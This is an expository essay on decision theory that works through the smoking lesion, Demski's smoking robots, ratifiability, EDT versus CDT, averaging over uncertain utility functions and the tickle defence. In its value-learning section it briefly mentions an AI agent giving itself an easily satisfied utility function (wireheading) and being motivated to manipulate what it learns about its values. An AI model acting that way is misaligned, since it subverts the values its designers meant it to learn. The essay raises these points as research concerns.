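In Treutlein's reversed case, where a smoke-lover gains from smoking only if the hunter destroys it, both options are ratifiable. If it has chosen to smoke, it is sure of its type, and smoking scores +10, against 0 for not smoking. As before, this requires that it can tell a deliberate choice from exploration. If it has chosen not to smoke, s is at most one half, and smoking scores −40 or less, against 0 for not smoking. The football fan has five ratifiable choices. Once he has picked a mug, it scores 9 and the other mugs score about −9.7 each, so he keeps it. Once he has decided to buy nothing, every mug scores −5, so he still buys nothing.

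The sensible choice is ratifiable in all these cases, while neither EDT nor CDT recommends it in all of them. But bad choices can be ratifiable too, so the smoke-lover in the reversed case may still refrain, and the fan may still go home without a mug or with the wrong one. Demski has to assume that some further process leads the fan to the right mug. He compares the bad ratifiable choices to self-fulfilling prophecies.

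The test also helps with the machine that suspects a cosmic ray has struck it. If a bizarre action would be strong evidence of a malfunction, the machine would prefer to shut down after learning that it had chosen that action, so the action is not ratifiable. Demski leaves open whether this would stop a damaged machine from taking the action, and thinks redundant calculations are better protection.

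### When several choices pass

An obvious way to choose among several ratifiable actions is to take the one with the highest expected utility. In the reversed case this gives the right result, since smoking scores +10 and not smoking 0. Demski, however, found a variant in which it goes wrong. Suppose that smoke-lovers also hate being smoke-lovers, and value being one at −1,000. With the other payoffs as in the reversed case, a smoke-lover's utilities are as follows:

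| Action | It is a smoke-lover | It is a non-smoke-lover |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes | −990 | −90 |
| Does not smoke | −1,000 | 0 |

Both actions are still ratifiable. A robot that has chosen to smoke is sure it is a smoke-lover, so it expects −990 from smoking and −1,000 from not smoking. A robot that has chosen not to smoke gives each type a probability of one half, so it expects −500 from not smoking and −540 from smoking. If the robot picks the ratifiable action with the higher expected utility, it compares −990 with −500 and doesn't smoke. But it is in fact a smoke-lover, so it gets −1,000 when it could have had −990. It loses 10 units to avoid learning its type, which is the mistake ratifiability was meant to prevent.

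The hatred can be much weaker than this. If a smoke-lover values being a smoke-lover at −h, smoking scores 10 − h and not smoking scores −h/2, so the robot refrains whenever h is more than 20.

Demski had earlier tried a different measure in the comments under *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. He scored each action by its gain, which is how much better it is than the alternative according to the beliefs the agent would have after choosing it. He thought this gave the right answer in Treutlein's case, but Treutlein pointed out an error in the calculation. Smoking gains 10 in that case and not smoking gains at least 40, because a robot that has chosen not to smoke thinks it has probably escaped a nasty illness. Demski agreed that the measure achieved less than he had thought. It also fails in the case of the self-hating smoke-lover, where the gains are again 10 and 40.

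Demski next suggests using CDT to choose among the ratifiable actions, since a self-hating smoke-lover is a smoke-lover whether it smokes or not. But it is unclear which beliefs the robot should use. If it uses its initial beliefs, smoking scores −540 and not smoking scores −500, so it again refrains. If it first updates on which ratifiable action it will choose, each action looks best assuming the robot will choose it, so the robot still can't decide between them. Demski concludes that choosing among ratifiable actions is the same problem as choosing an action, and that it apparently has no good general answer.

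One of Skyrms's examples, the Nice Demon, shows that a high expected utility can be a good reason to prefer one ratifiable action to another, so the difficulty is not all due to wishful thinking. A demon has predicted which of two acts the agent will choose and rewards her if the prediction is right, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. The agent is sure that the demon is right and 90 per cent sure that she will choose the first act. Both acts are ratifiable. If she uses CDT with her starting beliefs to choose between them, the first has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the second 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so she takes the first and gets 1. If she instead compares the expected utility of each act given that she chooses it, she takes the second and gets 2. An evidentialist will think that using CDT lost her a unit, while a causalist can reply that the demon had already made its prediction.

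Skyrms himself studied deliberation as a gradual process that starts with an undecided agent and ends in a stable state. The state she reaches depends on where she started and how she revised her beliefs along the way. The smoking robots cannot deliberate like this, because their world-models cannot receive information about which option their decision calculations are tending toward.

### When no choice passes

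Sometimes every action fails this test. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show a coin. Suppose our agent wins 1 if the coins differ and loses 1 if they match, and her opponent predicts her choice correctly 80 per cent of the time. Once she has chosen heads, she expects him to show heads too, so heads has an expected payoff of −0.6 and tails +0.6. She would then rather have chosen tails, but if she had chosen tails, she would prefer heads for the same reason.

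Demski's remedy is to let her choose a mixed strategy, a set of probabilities for picking her action at random. If she knows only that she will show each side with probability one half, and her opponent can't foresee the result, showing either side scores 0 and she has no reason to change. The fixed-point argument that game theorists use to prove that equilibria exist also guarantees that she has at least one mixed strategy she would have no reason to change.

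This may look like cheating, because the agent was supposed to learn what she had actually chosen and now learns only the odds. The philosopher James Joyce has defended the move. He distinguishes what CDT requires an agent to believe from what it requires her to do, and he favours the view that causalists always meant their theory to lead to equilibria like this. Demski concludes from this that a decision is a state of belief about what one will do. That state must be stable, and any action it leaves open is permissible.

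Skyrms is less sure that randomising is always possible. In his example, a Mean Demon makes the agent lose 50 for one act and 100 for the other whenever it has correctly predicted her choice, so neither act is ratifiable. If she loses nothing by tossing a coin and the demon cannot predict the result, she has a stable mixed strategy. But randomising might lose her more than it saves, or the demon might predict the toss. Skyrms thinks that an agent who sees that no choice is ratifiable may as well ignore ratifiability and take the act that looks best at the moment.

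Even an agent with exactly one ratifiable option may do better to choose something else. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example, which he credits to an earlier book by Skyrms. An agent can open one of two boxes, and whichever she opens is sure to contain at least a dollar, but neither choice is ratifiable. She can also open neither and receive one cent. If the predictor foresaw that she would open neither, both boxes are empty. Once she has decided to open neither, she therefore believes that the boxes are empty and has no reason to change her mind. This is her only ratifiable option, and it is plainly a bad one. Letting her toss a coin to choose a box might add a better ratifiable option, but opening neither would still be ratifiable.

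### When EDT and CDT permit the same choices

Jeffrey used ratifiability to make EDT agree with CDT, and causalists later used it to answer counterexamples such as Murder Lesion. Demski then turned it into a defence of EDT. He proved that an agent who knows her own mixed strategy may choose exactly the same mixed strategies under either theory, given the following assumptions:

1. Both theories start from the same Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities attached. Under CDT the agent reads the arrows as causes, and under EDT she uses only the probabilities.
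2. The agent gives a probability above some small ε only to actions that have the highest expected utility according to her theory.
3. She gives every action a probability of at least ε, so that she can form beliefs conditional on it.
4. She knows which mixed strategy she has chosen when she calculates the expected utilities.
5. Nothing influences her action directly except her choice of mixed strategy.

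The proof extends the earlier argument about hidden inputs. Call the mixed strategy D. Since D is the only thing that influences the action directly, an agent who knows D learns nothing more from the action about what lies behind it, so cutting the arrow into the action makes no difference:

P(o | a, D) = P(o | do(a), D).

Both theories then give the same expected utilities, and the same mixed strategies satisfy the other conditions. Demski regards the argument as a strong form of the tickle defence, in which the agent need not notice a craving as long as she knows what she is going to do. The theorem doesn't guarantee that two agents will act alike, because they may settle on different permitted strategies.

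The EDT robots avoid smoking only because their world-models cannot observe their decision calculations, which violates the fourth assumption. In the main example, smoke-lovers smoke at a rate of 1.5ε and non-smoke-lovers at ε, so a robot that knew its own rate was 1.5ε would know that it was a smoke-lover. Smoking would then score −90 and not smoking −100, and the robot would smoke as often as it could.

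Demski thinks most agents could satisfy this assumption fairly easily. They might read their own source code, know from experience what they do in such situations, or use a decision rule that searches for a self-consistent strategy. In a second version of the argument, the agent can be slightly wrong about her strategy, and the difference between her EDT and CDT scores approaches zero as her error does.

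Less obviously, the second assumption restricts the agent to ranking single actions by expected utility, even though she chooses a mixed strategy. If she ranked whole strategies instead, her choice of D could be evidence about its causes, and the two theories could disagree again. Demski replies that an agent who already knows her strategy cannot sensibly condition on having chosen a different one.

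The fifth assumption is the hardest to accept, as Demski later said. It rules out anything that influences both the agent's random choices and something else she cares about. One commenter objected that an introspective agent might well conclude that her decision was not the only influence on her action, since there could at least be some noise. Demski defends the assumption by arguing that an agent who learns about causes by experimenting would treat anything correlated with her random choices as an effect of them. He concedes that this defence is weak, because the assumption requires an absurd degree of trust in the randomising device.

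An evidentialist may also object that the agreement removes EDT's apparent advantage in Newcomb's problem and similar cases. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem cannot foresee the agent's random choices. An EDT agent who knows her own strategy then takes both boxes, since she already knows the information the predictor had. Similarly, if two copies of a program use different random numbers, each takes $1,000 for itself instead of sending the other $1,000,000. Demski accepts this result and thinks that such problems need other solutions, such as choosing a policy in advance.

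Philosophers have reached mixed conclusions about how far this agreement extends. Skyrms used the Nice Demon to prove that no coherent account of deliberation in which beliefs change smoothly can make EDT and CDT agree in every case by the time the agent acts. This is compatible with Demski's theorem because the demon violates the theorem's fifth assumption by foreseeing the act itself, including any random part. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Simon Huttegger argues more narrowly that, on an adequate understanding of rational deliberation, some deliberative processes in Newcomb's problem break the correlation between the agent's act and the state of the boxes, as the tickle defence requires.

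Demski became less optimistic about the wider argument after a colleague raised XOR blackmail, a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. An honest blackmailer who can predict the agent writes that he sent his letter only because either her house has termites or she will pay him, but not both. Under EDT she pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites, while under CDT she refuses, because paying has no effect on termites. Demski found that his framework could not represent the case, although the causal facts seem clear enough.

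### Treating a perfect predictor's forecast as an effect

The clearest failures involve predictors who foresee even random choices. In Death in Damascus, a man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow, either there or in Aleppo. Death has predicted which city the man will be in and written it down, and the man will die only if he is in that city.

Demski gives no payoffs, so suppose that survival is worth 100 and the journey to Aleppo reduces the man's payoff by 1. Neither city is a ratifiable choice. Let q be the probability that he stays, which is also the probability that Death wrote "Damascus". Under CDT, staying has an expected value of 100(1 − q) and leaving has an expected value of 100q − 1. These are equal when q is 0.505, so he leaves 49.5 per cent of the time. But Death has foreseen where he will end up, so the man dies either way. Under EDT, staying has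 an expected value of 0 and leaving has an expected value of −1, so he stays and avoids the journey.

To bring CDT into line, Demski proposes a "law of logical causality". Under this law, if learning of an event would change the probability an agent assigns to her own action, she must treat the event as an effect of that action. The man would be surer of staying if he learned that Death had written "Damascus", so he must treat the entry as an effect of where he goes. Leaving would then change the entry to "Aleppo", so a CDT agent also stays. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a CDT agent who obeys the law takes only the closed box.

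If a smoking robot knows its own decision, the law does not make its type an effect of smoking, because learning its type would tell it nothing new about whether it will smoke. Demski states the law only for agents who obey ratifiability and know their own decisions. Suppose instead that a robot does not know what it will decide, in a population where smoke-lovers smoke and non-smoke-lovers do not. Learning that it was a smoke-lover would raise its probability of smoking from one half to nearly one. If it applied the law anyway, it would treat its type as an effect of smoking, and a smoke-lover would give up cigarettes to avoid being a smoke-lover.

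Demski mentions a further complication. If being a smoke-lover made a robot's hand slip towards a cigarette after it had decided, its type would affect the probability of smoking even if it knew its decision, so under the law it would have to count its type as an effect. That seems wrong, since the factory fixed its type long before its hand slipped.

Readers also raised Troll Bridge as an objection. In this problem, devised by Sam Eisenstat, a troll will blow up a bridge under an agent if the agent's logic is inconsistent. The agent can prove that if it crosses, its logic must be inconsistent, so it does not cross, although crossing would be safe. One reader suggested that learning that its logic was consistent would change the agent's probability of crossing, and that the law would therefore require the agent to treat the consistency of arithmetic as an effect of its actions. Demski agreed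 and thought that this was what causes the agent's mistake. He suspected that the law is not justified in Troll Bridge, but he had not shown this, and he said the whole structure badly needed to be formalised.

Ratifiability changes the beliefs a robot uses to compare its options, but the robot still scores every outcome with its own hidden utility function. Treutlein's correction instead changes how the robot scores outcomes.

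## Averaging over the utility functions one might have

Demski attributed the robots' problem to a missing input, their utility function. Treutlein disagrees in his comment under *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. He says an agent that cannot condition on a fact just ignores it, which need not be a mistake. He suspects the mistake is in the robot's calculation. The robot is unsure of its type when it predicts what the hunter will do, but it scores the result as if it were sure.

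### Two assumptions in one sum

Take a smoke-lover that gives each type a probability of one half. For smoking, its decision calculation arrives at

0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (+10) = −40.

The second term covers the possibility that the agent is a non-smoke-lover. In that case, the agent values a cigarette at −1, so +10 is the wrong value for this term.

Treutlein's correction is to score each possibility with the utility function that goes with it. Write Sᵢ for the robot's being of type i and Uᵢ for that type's utility function. Then

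E[U | a] = Σ P(Sᵢ | a) · E[Uᵢ | Sᵢ, a],

where the sum runs over the types. With the two types equally likely, the robots' options score

smoking: 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5  
not smoking: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50.

One could defend the original sum, because people often use their current wants to judge situations in which they would want different things. Someone who loves music may be sorry to think of a life in which she never came to care for it, even though she wouldn't miss it in that life. By the same reasoning, a smoke-lover could give +10 to a cigarette smoked in a world where it has other tastes.

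But the music lover is imagining a life that she knows is not hers. The robot may actually be a non-smoke-lover, and if it is, it now wants to save the price of the cigarette. "If I were a non-smoke-lover" may call for the smoke-lover's utilities, but "if I am a non-smoke-lover" seems to call for the non-smoke-lover's. Since the robot's uncertainty is of the second kind, Treutlein's argument is stronger, at least for an agent that has to choose using only its beliefs.

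### Both types smoke

Nothing in the corrected formula depends on which utility function a robot actually has. Every robot knows the payoffs of both types and starts with the same beliefs, so smoke-lovers and non-smoke-lovers do the same sum and get the same ranking. Smoking is then no sign of being a smoke-lover. P(S₁ | a) stays at one half for both actions, and it makes no difference whether the robot follows EDT or CDT. Treutlein concludes that no conflict like Newcomb's problem arises. (The original Newcomb's problem is unaffected, because the agent there already knows her utility function.)

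The averaging robots all smoke, which is good for half of them. The table shows what each type gets under each rule, ignoring exploration.

| Rule | Smoke-lover | Non-smoke-lover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | −100 | 0 | −50 |
| CDT or ratifiability | −90 | 0 | −45 |
| Averaging | −90 | −1 | −45.5 |

The non-smoke-lover buys a cigarette it doesn't want and loses 1 unit every time it faces the decision. Under any of the other rules, it would have kept that unit. It also can't tell from its behaviour that it is making a mistake. A CDT robot that notices itself smoking can infer that it is a smoke-lover, but an averaging robot can't, because both types smoke under averaging.

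Before the robot knows its type, smoking is still a reasonable bet, with an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 1. The bet gets worse as smoke-lovers become rarer. If they make up a share n of the robots, the average payoff is −1 − 89n for smoking and −100n for not smoking, so the robots smoke only if n is more than one eleventh. Below that share, none of them smoke, and each smoke-lover gets 10 units less than it would have by smoking.

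An averaging robot would give up some utility to avoid this compromise. In the 50-50 case, it would give up as much as half a unit for a successor that could look up its type. In a related result, London and Mohseni (2025) find that agents who refine their preferences do better than naive expected utility maximisers.

### The other cases

Averaging gives an awkward result in Treutlein's own reversed case, where a smoke-lover gains from smoking only if the hunter destroys it before it falls ill. At 50-50, smoking scores

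0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45,

and not smoking scores 0. Neither type smokes, so the smoke-lover forgoes the 10 units that Treutlein thought an EDT robot was right to take. He had used this loss as an objection to CDT, and his formula incurs it as well. He could reply that refraining is the right choice for a robot that knows so little about itself. That was the commenter's view of the magic sword, which has the same payoffs. An averaging agent would pick up the sword only if more than ten elevenths of the kingdom were good, a slightly stricter condition than the nine tenths that a good person following CDT would require.

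Averaging does better with the self-hating smoke-lover, which values being a smoke-lover at −h. Each type is as likely after smoking as after not smoking, so the hatred lowers both scores by h/2 and cannot change their ranking. In the main example, smoking scores −45.5 − h/2 and not smoking scores −50 − h/2, so the robot smokes however large h is. It has no reason to choose an action just to believe that it is a different type. Choosing the ratifiable action with the highest expected utility did not prevent this mistake.

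The football fan also buys a mug. His candidate utility functions are those of the supporters of the four teams. Given his record of good purchases, each mug scores 9, as it does under EDT. Here his choice is evidence about his values, because the tiny bonus for his favourite team breaks the tie between the mugs. Without the bonus, supporters of every team would choose in the same way, so a purchase would give no evidence about which team he supports, and each mug would score −5. An averaging agent can therefore use evidence from its own choices, provided that something other than the averaged scores makes those choices depend on what it actually values.

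### Economists, assistants and value learners

Researchers applied this rule to people before they applied it to robots. In the 1970s, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot developed a theory of adaptive utility, in which a person is uncertain about her own utility function and learns about it from experience. Someone who has never eaten durian doesn't know how much she would enjoy it. She can still choose sensibly by weighing the possibilities, and her first taste will improve her later choices.

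In computer science, the uncertainty is more often about somebody else's values. Boutilier (2003) considers programs that make decisions for a user whose preferences aren't fully known. Such a program can assign probabilities to many possible utility functions, calculate an action's expected utility under each, and average the results. He calls this average "expected expected utility". The same approach underlies several methods for learning a user's preferences through a series of questions, as well as the theory of games with incomplete information, in which players don't know one another's payoffs.

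Daniel Dewey extended the idea to an agent that acts for itself. According to LessWrong's *Value learning*, he argued in 2011 that an agent trained to maximise rewards might pursue them in ways its designers never intended. He proposed instead giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for assigning each one a probability based on the agent's history of actions and observations.

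The agent has to look ahead to the probabilities it will have after it acts. *Value learners and wireheading* illustrates this with a sandwich-delivery drone that behaves sensibly only if it judges each action by the utility function it will have afterwards. The post argues that this doesn't leave the drone free to give itself a utility function that is easy to satisfy, because the probability rule, which is part of the agent's definition, settles in advance which actions and observations may change the utility function. The rule matters a great deal because an agent's existing values may give it a motive to manipulate what it learns, as Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection*.

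### A pool that amounts to one function

Dewey's pool is less exotic than it looks. Let h be a complete history. The agent values it at

V(h) = Σ P(U | h) · U(h),

where the sum runs over the utility functions in the pool. Since the designer fixes both the pool and the probability rule at the start, V gives every history a definite number. V is therefore itself a utility function, and an agent with the pool behaves exactly like an agent that has only V and is certain of it.

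For the smoking robots, a complete history includes whether the hunter came, which settles the robot's type. Smoking is worth −90 if he came and −1 if he didn't, and not smoking is worth −100 if he came and 0 if he didn't. These four numbers are the robot's V. We could say the robot knows that it wants to smoke if the hunter is coming and not to smoke if he isn't, and is uncertain only about whether he is coming.

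Under this description, uncertainty about values becomes ordinary uncertainty about the world, which decision theory can already handle. But the pool does not determine how a smoke-lover's pleasure compares with a non-smoke-lover's expense, so whoever writes down V has to decide.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that people cannot adequately describe their values with any set of rules, and that machines should learn those values statistically. Such a machine would still have to combine different people's values into a single scale, and the book has a section on normalising utility values.

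### No common scale

The numbers in a utility function normally represent one agent's preferences, including its preferences among gambles. Those preferences don't fix the numbers completely. We can multiply them all by the same positive number, or add the same constant to each, and the agent will still make the same choices. Temperature scales have the same freedom, since Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different zeros and different sizes of degree.

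This freedom is harmless as long as each robot uses a single utility function, but it matters when a robot averages two. Suppose we multiply the non-smoke-lover's utilities by 20. Smoking now costs it 20 and destruction 2,000. It has exactly the same preferences as before, yet the averaging robot's scores become

smoking: 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−20) = −55  
not smoking: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50,

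and now neither type smokes. Any factor above 10 reverses the decision. No robot has changed its mind about anything, so it seems that a choice of notation has decided whether the robots smoke.

According to Boutilier, the central weakness of expected expected utility is that its recommendations depend on how one represents each utility function. He goes back to the axioms of decision theory to find the conditions under which averaging over utility functions makes sense.

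Adding a constant to one type's utilities can also distort the robot's choice. If actions give no evidence about the robot's type, the constant adds the same amount to every action's score. But if they do give evidence, adding 100 to one type's utilities favours any action that suggests the robot is of that type. The robot would then have a reason to self-signal that came only from how the utilities were written down.

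A 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi supports taking a weighted sum but doesn't determine the weights. He considered an observer who judges on behalf of a group, where the observer and all the members maximise expected utility. If the observer prefers one option to another whenever every member does, then the observer's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. We can put a robot's candidate utility functions in place of the members'. But multiplying one function by 20 has the same effect as giving it 20 times the weight, and the theorem permits either weight.

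### Proposals for a scale

Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask how someone should act if she is unsure which moral theory is true. If a lie is wrong under one theory and recommended under another, she may want to know under which theory the choice matters more, but neither theory provides a unit for making that comparison.

Andrew Sepielli has suggested using something the theories agree about as a common measure. For the robots, destruction is the obvious candidate. If destruction counts as −100 for both types, then smoking lowers a non-smoke-lover's utility by 1, and the robots smoke. But different points of agreement can produce different scales. Suppose both types also like new batteries, and that a new battery is worth 20 to a smoke-lover and 1 to a non-smoke-lover on the original figures. If we make batteries count equally instead, we multiply the non-smoke-lover's utilities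 by 20, and the robots don't smoke.

Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory equal stakes in each decision by assigning the same top value to each theory's best available option and the same bottom value to its worst. If these values are 1 and 0, a smoke-lover gives 1 to smoking and 0 to not smoking, a non-smoke-lover does the reverse, and each option averages 0.5. The method treats a preference worth 10 and one worth 1 as equally strong. Critics find this hard to accept in morality, where a choice can be trivial under one theory and grave under another.

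It also makes the scale depend on which options are available. Suppose the robot could also jump into a furnace. For a smoke-lover, this is no worse than waiting for the hunter without a cigarette, so its scores for the other two options stay the same. For a non-smoke-lover, the furnace is so bad that the score for smoking rises to 0.99, while not smoking scores 1. Smoking now averages 0.995 and not smoking 0.5, so adding an option that neither type would take has broken the tie between them.

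Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord instead favour scaling each theory's values to have the same variance. They argue that this gives every theory equal influence. If the four outcomes in the main example are weighted equally, the two types' utilities already have almost the same variance, because most of it comes from whether the hunter destroys the robot. Equalising the variances would multiply the non-smoke-lover's utilities by only about 1.005, and the robots would smoke. But someone has to decide which outcomes to include and how much weight to give each. If we leave out the outcomes in which the hunter destroys the robot, the factor becomes exactly 10, and the robots are indifferent.

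An agent can also choose without a common scale. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended acting on whichever theory one finds most probable, however much is at stake according to the others. If the robots are split 50-50, this rule gives them no guidance. Otherwise they do whatever the more common type prefers. A standard objection is that the result can depend on how finely one divides the theories. If 60 per cent of the robots love smoking, the robots smoke. But if half of those prefer a different brand, the largest single type is the 40 per cent who don't want to smoke, so the robots don't smoke.

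None of these proposals provides a scale that everyone must accept. This matters less for the robots, because averaging favors smoking with any factor below 10, so rough agreement about scale is enough. An engineer who builds an averaging robot can also choose a scale. But that choice is a judgement about how much each type's wants should count, and the robot cannot derive it from the preferences themselves.

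### Can the smoking robots follow the rule?

To follow Treutlein's formula, a robot has to look up both types' utility functions in its world-model and give each one a weight. Demski's robots always calculate with their real utility function, so they would have to disconnect it and use the two from the world-model instead.

Someone could build such a robot, but it would have open uncertainty. Treutlein's formula therefore describes the calculation of a differently designed robot more than it corrects the self-ignorant robot's calculation. Averaging also loses something useful by replacing the robot's real utility function with a guess. The original sum may rest on inconsistent assumptions, but under CDT the real utility function still leads each type to the right choice in the main example, without the world-model's help.

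It is also unclear what would make an averaging robot a smoke-lover. In Demski's design, a smoke-lover is a robot whose calculation gives smoking an extra 10. Averaging robots of both types do the same calculation, so they must differ in some other way, perhaps in how much they enjoy the cigarette once they have lit it. That is a natural way to think about the durian, since the diner is uncertain about an experience she hasn't had yet, and how much she would enjoy it doesn't determine whether she tries it. Averaging therefore suits her, but it suits the smoking robots only if they too have yet to discover their values and those values don't already determine what they do.

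## Can an agent act on values it does not know?

The four rules disagree about the robots only because the robots do not know their type. Once a smoke-lover knows its type, s is 1 whether or not it smokes, so EDT, CDT, ratifiability and averaging all give −90 for smoking and −100 for not smoking. In Treutlein's reversed case, a smoke-lover that knows its type smokes and gains 10, and a football fan who remembers his team buys the right mug. Whether the disagreement matters for real agents therefore depends on whether an agent could use a utility function without knowing it, and on how hard it would be to find out.

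### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells worked out the tickle defence in detail in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982). The "tickle" is the urge that an agent feels before she acts. For the original smoking lesion, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The lesion does not move the agent's hand. It makes her smoke only by giving her desires and beliefs that favour smoking.
2. She knows what she desires and believes when she starts to deliberate.
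3. Among people who have the same desires and beliefs and decide in the same way, those with the lesion are no more likely to smoke than those without it.
4. Once she has taken her own desires and beliefs into account, smoking therefore tells her nothing more about the lesion.

If D stands for those desires and beliefs, the conclusion is

P(lesion | smokes, D) = P(lesion | does not smoke, D).

Her craving is already evidence that she is more likely to get cancer, and refusing the cigarette gives her no further evidence. Her probability of cancer is then the same for both actions, so she smokes under EDT, as she would under CDT.

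*Smoking Lesion*, an online statement of the problem, similarly stipulates that smoking and cancer are not correlated among people who have the lesion, or among people who lack it. This does not help an agent who cannot observe the lesion. Eells's agent can observe her desires, which lie between the lesion and the act in the causal chain.

The argument is weakest at its second step. David Lewis, a leading defender of CDT, granted in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981) that the tickle defence succeeds for a fully rational agent, if being fully rational includes knowing oneself. But he thought decision theory should also be useful to agents who fall short of that. We can ask what it would be rational for such an agent to do, and whether her way of deciding will lead her to do it.

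Eells later extended the defence to an agent who is unsure at first how her desires will balance out. As she deliberates, she notices which way she is leaning, which gives her more information before she acts. Demski's robots can't notice their own leanings in this way either.

### How strong the tickle has to be

Eells's agent knows all her relevant desires, while the robots know none of theirs. Most real agents presumably know some but not all of theirs, so it is worth working out how much self-knowledge a robot would need.

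Suppose we give each robot a craving detector that its world-model can read. The detector identifies the robot's type correctly with probability r, whichever type it is. Since the factory made equal numbers of both types, a share r of the robots whose detectors read "smoke-lover" are smoke-lovers. An EDT robot with that reading is in the same position as one from a factory where a share r of the robots are smoke-lovers, so the earlier results apply with n equal to r.

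If r is below 0.9, smoke-lovers with the correct reading still smoke only slightly more often than they would by exploration. If r is above 0.9, they smoke with probability 10 − 9/r. Smoke-lovers with the wrong reading almost never smoke. Ignoring exploration, the share of all smoke-lovers that smoke is therefore

r × (10 − 9/r) = 10r − 9.

| Accuracy of the detector, r | EDT smoke-lovers that smoke | CDT smoke-lovers that smoke |
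|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no information) | almost none | all |
| 0.9 | almost none | all |
| 0.95 | about 50% | all |
| 0.99 | about 90% | all |
| 1 | all | all |

A detector that is right four times out of five barely brings the two theories closer together. The accuracy required depends on the stakes. Destruction is ten times as bad as smoking is good, so the detector has to be right more than nine times out of ten. If destruction were worth −1,000, the detector would have to be right more than 99 times out of 100.

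CDT needs the same accuracy in the reversed case. There, a CDT smoke-lover smokes only if s is more than 0.9, and the reading "smoke-lover" sets s to r. With partial introspection, each theory therefore still makes its own mistake until the introspection is very accurate.

A robot might instead learn its type from a record of its past choices, but an EDT robot's choices provide little evidence of its type. Among EDT robots, smoke-lovers smoke only one and a half times as often as non-smoke-lovers, so at an exploration rate of 1 per cent, it would typically take a log of about 2,000 decisions by a smoke-lover to favour the correct type by nine to one. A CDT robot could infer its type from a single deliberate choice. The EDT robot's ignorance of its type leads it to avoid evidence about itself, which helps to keep it ignorant.

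### Is it just bad design?

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski admits that the robots are badly designed and says he would like an example without this flaw but does not have one. He also recognises that the robots' trouble may depend on the details of how he made them ignorant of their utility functions, in which case an engineer could give them access to those functions and leave their decision theory alone.

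A commenter proposed the risky mission while trying to find a better example. In it, an agent can run a computation, at a penalty, before deciding whether to go ahead. The penalty was included only to explain why the agent had a choice to make. Without it, running the computation first would be worth 44.5, less than the 89 that the commenter expected an EDT agent to assign to going ahead immediately.

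Demski thought this underestimated EDT in a common way. People imagine an EDT agent wagging a dog's tail to make the dog happy, because happy dogs wag their tails. But the agent would condition on the fact that it had wagged the tail, which has no obvious connection with the dog's mood. The same applies to setting out on the mission without the computation.

The commenter, who later admitted the confusion, had mixed up two ways of dividing the process into computation and action. If running the computation is an action, the agent knows whether it has done so. If the computation is part of the mechanism that produces every decision, the agent cannot choose whether to run it. The example seems to work only if one switches between these descriptions.

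The mission also differs from the smoking robots' problem, as the commenter had already noticed. The agent's chance of success is hard to compute, so the agent doesn't know it and can't use it in its decision calculation, whereas a robot's decision calculation uses its utility function every time.

Demski's two natural cases of a hidden input, the cosmic ray and the consistency of the agent's own logic, do not involve bad design in the same sense. No program can rule out a cosmic ray. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so better introspection would not tell the agent whether its logic is consistent. Eisenstat also had a version in which the agent assigns probabilities to mathematical statements instead of proving them. That version conflicts with logical induction, a well-regarded method for assigning such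 probabilities, so Demski was unsure whether the problem would ever arise for a well-built agent.

The agent's utility function is not the missing fact in either case. A programmer who writes a utility function into a machine could let the machine read it, since the function is a finite piece of text. Hidden values are more likely in agents whose values nobody wrote down. Demski suggested two kinds, AI systems and people. He thought his design was not unrealistic as an extrapolation of the AI systems of 2017, and not a particularly bad model of one aspect of people's ignorance about their own values.

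### Cold water and long life

The best-known experiment on people who choose an action for what it indicates is in George Quattrone and Amos Tversky's *Causal Versus Diagnostic Contingencies* (1984). Thirty-eight students held an arm in very cold water for as long as they could bear it, then again after some exercise. Before the second attempt, the students heard that people have one of two types of heart, one associated with a long life and the other with heart disease and an early death. Half heard that people with the healthy type can bear cold water for longer after exercise, and the other half heard that they can bear it for less time.

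The type of heart corresponds to the lesion. A student can decide when to take her arm out of the water, but her decision will not change which type of heart she has. Most of the students still changed how long they kept their arms in the water, in the direction that indicated a long life. Only nine of the 38 said afterwards that they had tried to do so. Most of those who denied it concluded that they had the healthy type of heart, while most of the nine who admitted it did not draw that conclusion.

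The tickle defence predicts the last result. If a student knows that she kept her arm in the water to get good news, that motive explains her behaviour, so her time is little evidence about her heart. The others could take comfort from their times only because they did not recognise their motive. An EDT agent who recognised that motive would take it into account and see nothing to gain from keeping her arm in longer.

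Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and York Hagmayer found a similar limit in *Self-Deception Requires Vagueness* (2010). In four experiments, they asked people to track dots on a screen as quickly as they could, and told them that speed was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. People adjusted their speed to look more intelligent when the feedback on their performance was vague, but not when they received precise figures. People seem able to deceive themselves in this way only if they can misread what they are doing.

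These experiments make the robots' behaviour seem less strange, but they concern people's beliefs about their hearts and intelligence rather than their values. A student can be mistaken about why she left her arm in the water and still know that she wants to live a long time.

### Paying for a better opinion of oneself

Economists have built models in which what a person does not know is closer to her values. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec (2003), in *Self-Signaling and Diagnostic Utility in Everyday Decision Making*, consider someone with a trait θ, such as generosity or strength of will, that affects her choices but that she can't observe directly. Her utility from an action x has two parts:

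V(x, θ) = u(x, θ) + λ Σ P(θ′ | x) · v(θ′).

The first part, u, is what she gets from the outcome. In the second, v(θ′) is how much she would like to have trait θ′, P(θ′ | x) is the probability she assigns to having it after seeing herself do x, and λ is how much her opinion of herself matters to her. The sum runs over the traits she might have.

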